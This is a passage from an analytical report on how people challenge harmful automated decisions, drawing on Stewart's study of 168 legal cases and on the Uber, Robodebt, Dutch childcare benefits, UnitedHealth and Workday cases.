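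British officials can already refuse some information requests as too costly or vexatious. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* points out that, under the regulator's guidance, officials consider a request's burden, motive and value, not how someone wrote it. This is fairer than trying to detect AI. Short forms are also fairer than fees. Nadia needs only one sentence about her double wages and room to attach two payslips, so a word limit would spare the office the other three pages. A student disputing an accusation of cheating might need more space.

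### An old barrier or a new queue

Loosemore (2026), in *The end to governing in prose*, argues that public services have implicitly treated the effort of writing a claim as a sign of sincerity and need, and that this assumption was often wrong. The interviews near Chennai and in Boston support his argument, since lost wages and missed letters stopped people regardless of the merits of their case. Some governments have also relied on people not claiming. Schmitz and colleagues note, for example, that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on past take-up. If AI helps more people get what they are already legally entitled to, the extra cost results from that entitlement, not from misuse of the complaints system.

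Delays still occur, and they hurt people with urgent cases most. A tenant facing eviction gains little from an easier appeal if it takes six months longer to be heard. Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain to be moderate so far. Fees that would permanently keep out poor claimants are hard to justify at that level, but moderate strain is a good reason to hire staff and simplify forms before the backlog grows.

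The best way to shorten the queue is to give people less to complain about. Loosemore proposes that the state make people an offer based on what it already knows: "We think you're entitled to this. Tell us if we've got it wrong." *When AI floods government services*, by the Dutch research organisation TNO Vector, also suggests paying some benefits without an application. But this would mean more automated decisions, made by rules simple enough for a machine to apply, and Loosemore accepts that it would leave less room for judgement. It would also do little for people missing from the state's records.

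### Software that sorts complaints about software

In 21 of the 84 cases, public bodies responded with AI tools, for example to summarise opinion in thousands of planning comments or to spot forged medical certificates. Most of these tools handle a single step. As complaints increase, offices will be tempted to let software do more. A second program could then review Nadia's objection to the first, read the same wrong income record and confirm the refusal. Requiring a human reviewer, as the Digital Services Act does, won't help if a tired employee accepts every answer the software suggests.

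Automatically sorting complaints can do harm even when a person makes the final decision. If four claimants with double wage payments use the same chatbot, their letters may be almost identical. A filter built to catch mass complaints could discard three as duplicates, even though their similarity is the best clue that the benefit software has a fault. The same filter could instead group the letters and alert whoever maintains that software. An office can check whether its filter is discarding valid complaints by having staff read a random sample of those it sets aside.

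## Court cases, regulators' fines and public inquiries

Courts, regulators and public inquiries can often make a company hand over the records of how its software reached a decision, which a chatbot can't do, even if it can draft a lawsuit. Stewart's proposal for a right to query software draws on a study of 168 legal cases that compares challengers who had access to such evidence with those who didn't.

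### 168 legal cases

The cases date from 2012 to 2025 and come from 19 countries, though about four-fifths are American. Stewart searched two legal databases, reviewed about 800 results, and added published enforcement actions by American regulators. Stewart found more cases in academic surveys, news investigations and campaign groups' lists. In each case, an algorithm played a material part in a decision that harmed someone, and somebody formally challenged it.

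Challengers had full access to the evidence if they obtained the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. They had partial access if they saw only outputs or could infer a pattern from figures about many people. A case counted as successful if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment or injunction for the challenger, or a formal finding by a regulator.

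| Evidence access | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate in closed cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Of the 109 closed cases with some access, 101 succeeded, compared with one of the 11 without. The one success without access was in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts of unemployment claimants in 2021 after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

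Explanations seemed to make little difference to whether challengers won. Those who had access to the evidence won 92% to 94% of the time, whether the organisation had explained its decision well, partly or not at all. Four challengers got a detailed explanation but no access to the evidence, and all four lost.

### Why access may not be what wins cases

Stewart does not claim that access causes success, and the pattern could have other explanations. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. Judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong, and defendants may settle once they see what they would have to disclose.

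Suppose there are 100 strong claims, which always win, and 100 weak ones, which always lose. Judges grant access in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones. Challengers with access then win 90% of the time and those without it win 10%, even though access changed none of the results.

The way Stewart found the cases probably raised the success rate too. Stewart took consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings from the regulators' records, and nearly all of these count as successes by definition. Regulators can demand evidence, so in most of these cases they also had access to it.

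The distinction between partial access and no access also depends partly on the quality of the claim. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable allegation, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they alleged only that it was biased. Specific allegations are more likely to win, whether or not they came from access to the system.

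Stewart coded all the cases alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same answer on access in 47, which shows consistency but not that another coder would agree. The paper's main text describes disputes involving Redfin, LinkedIn and Macy's as failures despite access, but its appendix lists all three as having no access. The appendix contains 14 closed cases without access, not 11. In three of those, Uber or Lyft drivers lost because courts held them to arbitration clauses in their contracts, so better evidence about the software would not have helped.

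Only 11 cases without access have been decided, and one succeeded. Even if those 11 were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to 41%. Another 17 cases without access are still open. If all 17 succeeded and all 31 open cases with access failed, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. That outcome is very unlikely, but it shows how much the gap depends on undecided cases.

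Six of the eight challenges that failed despite access were lawsuits against online platforms. Most plaintiffs weren't contesting a decision about themselves. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, for example, relatives of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that YouTube's recommendations had helped Islamic State. Stewart records full access in all six cases and blames the defeats on Section 230, an American law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

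That account needs correcting, because the Supreme Court decided *Twitter v. Taamneh* under an anti-terrorism law and sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court without ruling on Section 230. Judges dismissed all six lawsuits before the platforms had to disclose internal records. At that stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the law allows the claim. The six cases therefore show that people can lose for reasons unrelated to evidence, but not what happens after a full examination of the algorithm. Moving them to the group without access would change the figures to 101 of 103 and 1 of 17.

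### Uber drivers and the €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority found that, between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers in Europe for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and could permanently close their accounts if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The European Data Protection Board summarises the decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

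The complaint began in France with 171 drivers. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss group that helped them get their data, dates the complaint to 2019 in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) and names the drivers' leader, Brahim Ben Ali, as the first complainant. The French data protection authority, CNIL, dates it to 2020 in *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL says the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on the drivers' behalf that year and added to the complaint in 2021. The case then moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

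Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare or accepting trips they seemed not to intend to complete, according to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Dutch regulator decided that these suspensions, and those for low ratings, broke the GDPR's restriction on decisions made solely by software. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the suspensions.

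The regulator found no human check, so it did not have to judge whether one was good enough. CNIL describes a "complete absence" of human intervention. Uber disagrees, and told Sterling that its policies include human review and a chance to object, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that software had never made the decision to close an account permanently. It also called the fine disproportionate, since it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes everyone suspended over suspected fraud and covers only one of the four or five years in dispute.

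The size of the fine reflects Uber's turnover more than the number of drivers. The legal maximum is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or about €1.78 billion based on Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The €825 million fine is a little under half of the maximum.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The same group of drivers had already prompted a Dutch fine of €10 million in 2023 over information for drivers, and another of €290 million in 2024 over transfers of their data to the United States. Uber is contesting both. None of this money would go to the drivers. PersonalData.IO's founder told Sterling that the organisation was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

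### The two employees in Kraków

A separate group of drivers did get a ruling on human checks from the Amsterdam courts. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, by applying dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision (BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*). In March 2021, the district court accepted that a unanimous decision by two employees was human intervention (WageIndicator's *March 2021*).

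The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that the work of its staff in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court also had no examples of the team contacting a suspended driver and deciding the case based on that conversation. Jacob Turner, a lawyer who worked on the drivers' side, notes that the decisions therefore counted as solely automated (Turner, 2023).

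The two courts disagreed about what Uber had to prove about the same arrangement. The district court asked whether people made the final decision, while the appeal court asked what those people had actually done, which is harder for a company to show by describing staff roles. The appeal court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

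The drivers did not get the information straight away after winning. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had failed to comply in the cases of two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to their union, ADCU, in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

### Robodebt

Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with tax office records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total. The software therefore divided that total by 26, as if people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

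If a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, the software would assign her an income of A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year. She would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, though she had reported everything correctly. To clear herself, she might have to find payslips from years earlier. Nadia's benefit office made a similar assumption when it treated one double payment as her normal income.

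The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averages did not fit the law. The scheme started the following year anyway. By early 2017, people who had received debt notices were complaining to the agency, to members of parliament and to journalists, and sharing their experiences through the #NotMyDebt campaign.

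Several official bodies took up the complaints that year. In an April report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the letters and the burden on claimants but did not call the scheme unlawful. Ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. In June, a Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme, but the government continued it.

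The clearest early warning came in March 2017, when Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an averaged income could not prove a debt. He reached the same conclusion in other cases over the following months. The government did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so an appeal would have made the legal problem public. Claimants who won had their debts reconsidered, but the agency kept sending notices to everyone else.

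Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a test case for Madeleine Masterton in February 2019. The government recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. In June, the service brought a second case, for Deanna Amato. The government had taken her tax refund to pay a supposed debt, and her claim for interest on that money helped keep the case going after the government dropped the debt. Meanwhile, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that the averaging was unlawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded Amato's case.

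In 2021, the Federal Court said the scheme had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A class action secured refunds, the cancellation of the remaining debts and A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

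### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit. For years it demanded the whole amount back for certain mistakes, even a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. A parent who had received €20,000 and failed to pay €200 of their own share could have to repay all of it. Many families lost savings, jobs or homes.

Software was only part of the cause of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications by risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Until 2018, one factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then decided how much families had to repay, under a rule that courts had approved. In some of the worst cases, a fraud team had targeted all the customers of one childcare agency, without needing risk scores. A better model would have selected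 different families, but officials following the rule would still have demanded full repayment.

Parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven were among the first to object, after the tax authority stopped their benefits in 2014. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took their cases to the authority and the courts. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families and recommended that the authority apologise and compensate them. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, had written a memo that March advising it to compensate parents. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020.

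The affair became a political crisis after two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw kept asking for documents. In October 2019, the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law that it had upheld for years. The authority stopped using the risk model in 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

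The government offered each affected parent at least €30,000. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the number recognised as victims later rose to around 40,000. Paying each of them the minimum would total about €1.2 billion, before any compensation for larger losses.

Parents in the Dutch affair could go to court, but many lost because judges applied the rule as the tax authority did. This counts against the idea that people mainly need a better route to a judge. Stewart classes both the Dutch affair and Robodebt as successes with full access to evidence, which is accurate about how they ended but leaves out the years when complaints failed.

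### UnitedHealth and Workday

Two American lawsuits could affect very large numbers of people. Stewart recorded both as open at the end of 2024, and judges allowed both to proceed in 2025.

Families of two deceased Medicare Advantage patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in November 2023, in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. They say the insurer used a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, to override doctors and end payment too early. UnitedHealth says the program only helps staff plan care and does not decide coverage. The families alleged that the program had a 90% error rate because insurers reversed about that share of denials on appeal. As with other insurance appeals, that figure covers only the few denials that people disputed.

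In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The families could continue with claims for breach of contract and bad faith because UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that doctors and clinical staff would make coverage decisions. The court can therefore examine whether people or software made the decisions, without first settling whether each denial was medically right. Internal records are well suited to answering this narrower question.

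In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination (*Mobley v. Workday*). Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and none hired him. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. Workday denies discriminating and says that employers make the hiring decisions.

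In July 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday might be liable as the employers' agent if it screened job applicants for them. The ruling matters to people who can't tell whether to blame an organisation or its supplier. In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, open to people aged 40 and over whom Workday's software had screened out since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers using its tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications in that period. Neither the Minnesota decision nor the California decisions settled whether use of the software broke the law.

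### Time, people and change

| Route | Time taken | People it reached | Change to the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator (Uber) | About six years from complaint to fine, with an appeal pending | 171 complainants, and other drivers in Europe through the change in practice | Uber has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board |
| Drivers' lawsuit (Uber) | Two years from the first ruling to the appeal ruling | A small group of drivers | An order to disclose data, with no order to redesign the system |
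| Tribunal appeals (Robodebt) | Rulings from March 2017 | Each person who appealed | None for 32 months |
| Test case (Robodebt) | About five months | Potentially everyone with an averaged debt | The government stopped relying on averaging |
| Objections, press and parliament (Dutch benefits) | About five years until the court changed its reading of the law | About 40,000 recognised parents | A new reading of the law, and no more risk model |
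| Group lawsuits (UnitedHealth, Workday) | No ruling on the software after 15 and 27 months | Possibly very many | None ordered at that point |

The Amato case looks fast because it came after more than two years of complaints, tribunal rulings and press coverage. By then, its lawyers knew which legal point to attack. If Amato had sued in 2016, the government might have defended the scheme for longer. The Uber fine looks slow partly because the regulator dealt with three sets of violations one after another. These times also can't be taken as typical, since cases that faded out after a year rarely lead to an inquiry or news coverage.

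The public inquiry into Robodebt, a Royal Commission, reported almost four years after the scheme had stopped, so it helped nobody quickly. But it found legal advice and internal emails that no tribunal had seen, and that evidence led to the second round of compensation. A regulator's fine is better at changing a company's conduct than at making up for lost income. Group lawsuits can compensate people without changing the company's conduct if they end in a payment and the company keeps its software.

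### When one win reaches other people

Robodebt shows two ways an organisation can lose individual cases and carry on. It can accept an unpublished ruling without applying it to anyone else, as the Australian government did with the tribunal. It can also give a determined challenger what they asked for before a court rules, as the government did with Masterton. The challenger's lawyer usually has to advise accepting the offer, since the client came for help with a debt. The organisation then avoids a court ruling, which is the only part of the case that would have helped other people.

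The remedy can also be too narrow. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that on 14 April 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers it had dismissed by algorithm. Uber had not taken part in the case, so the judge heard no defence. The Dutch regulator later fined Uber for incidents that continued into 2022. Changing one practice can also leave others in place. In 2026, the Dutch foundation WIE International was bringing a collective claim over how Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides.

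One good counterexample closely resembles Nadia's problem. Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers in Britain claimed Universal Credit, a benefit that depends on monthly earnings. When their employers paid them early because of a weekend or bank holiday, the system counted two months' wages in one month and cut their benefit. They won in the High Court in January 2019, and the Court of Appeal ruled in June 2020 that the government's refusal to deal with the problem was irrational. That November, the government changed the regulations so that officials could move one of the payments to another month for any claimant with the same problem.

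Stewart's list includes other cases. A lawsuit by Mary Louis, who held a housing voucher, led the tenant-screening company SafeRent to pay $2.275 million and modify its algorithm. The British government withdrew software that sorted visa applications after campaigners asked a court to review it. In Arkansas, disabled people challenged an algorithm that had cut their hours of home care, and the state changed its system.

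Most of these challengers attacked a rule that applied to many people, and they had lawyers or campaign groups that wanted a general result. Proving that one figure in a person's file is wrong gives the organisation no reason to check other files. Tomas could win his case against the bank by showing that the debt belongs to another man, but the scoring company could keep mixing up people with similar names. His case would help more people if he could show that the company's matching method caused the mistake, but he would need records about other people, which a regulator can demand and he usually can't.

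A changed system may also have faults. Arkansas replaced its algorithm with another assessment tool, and some people lost care under that one too. They had to start again and learn a new set of rules, and the old ruling was of limited use to them.
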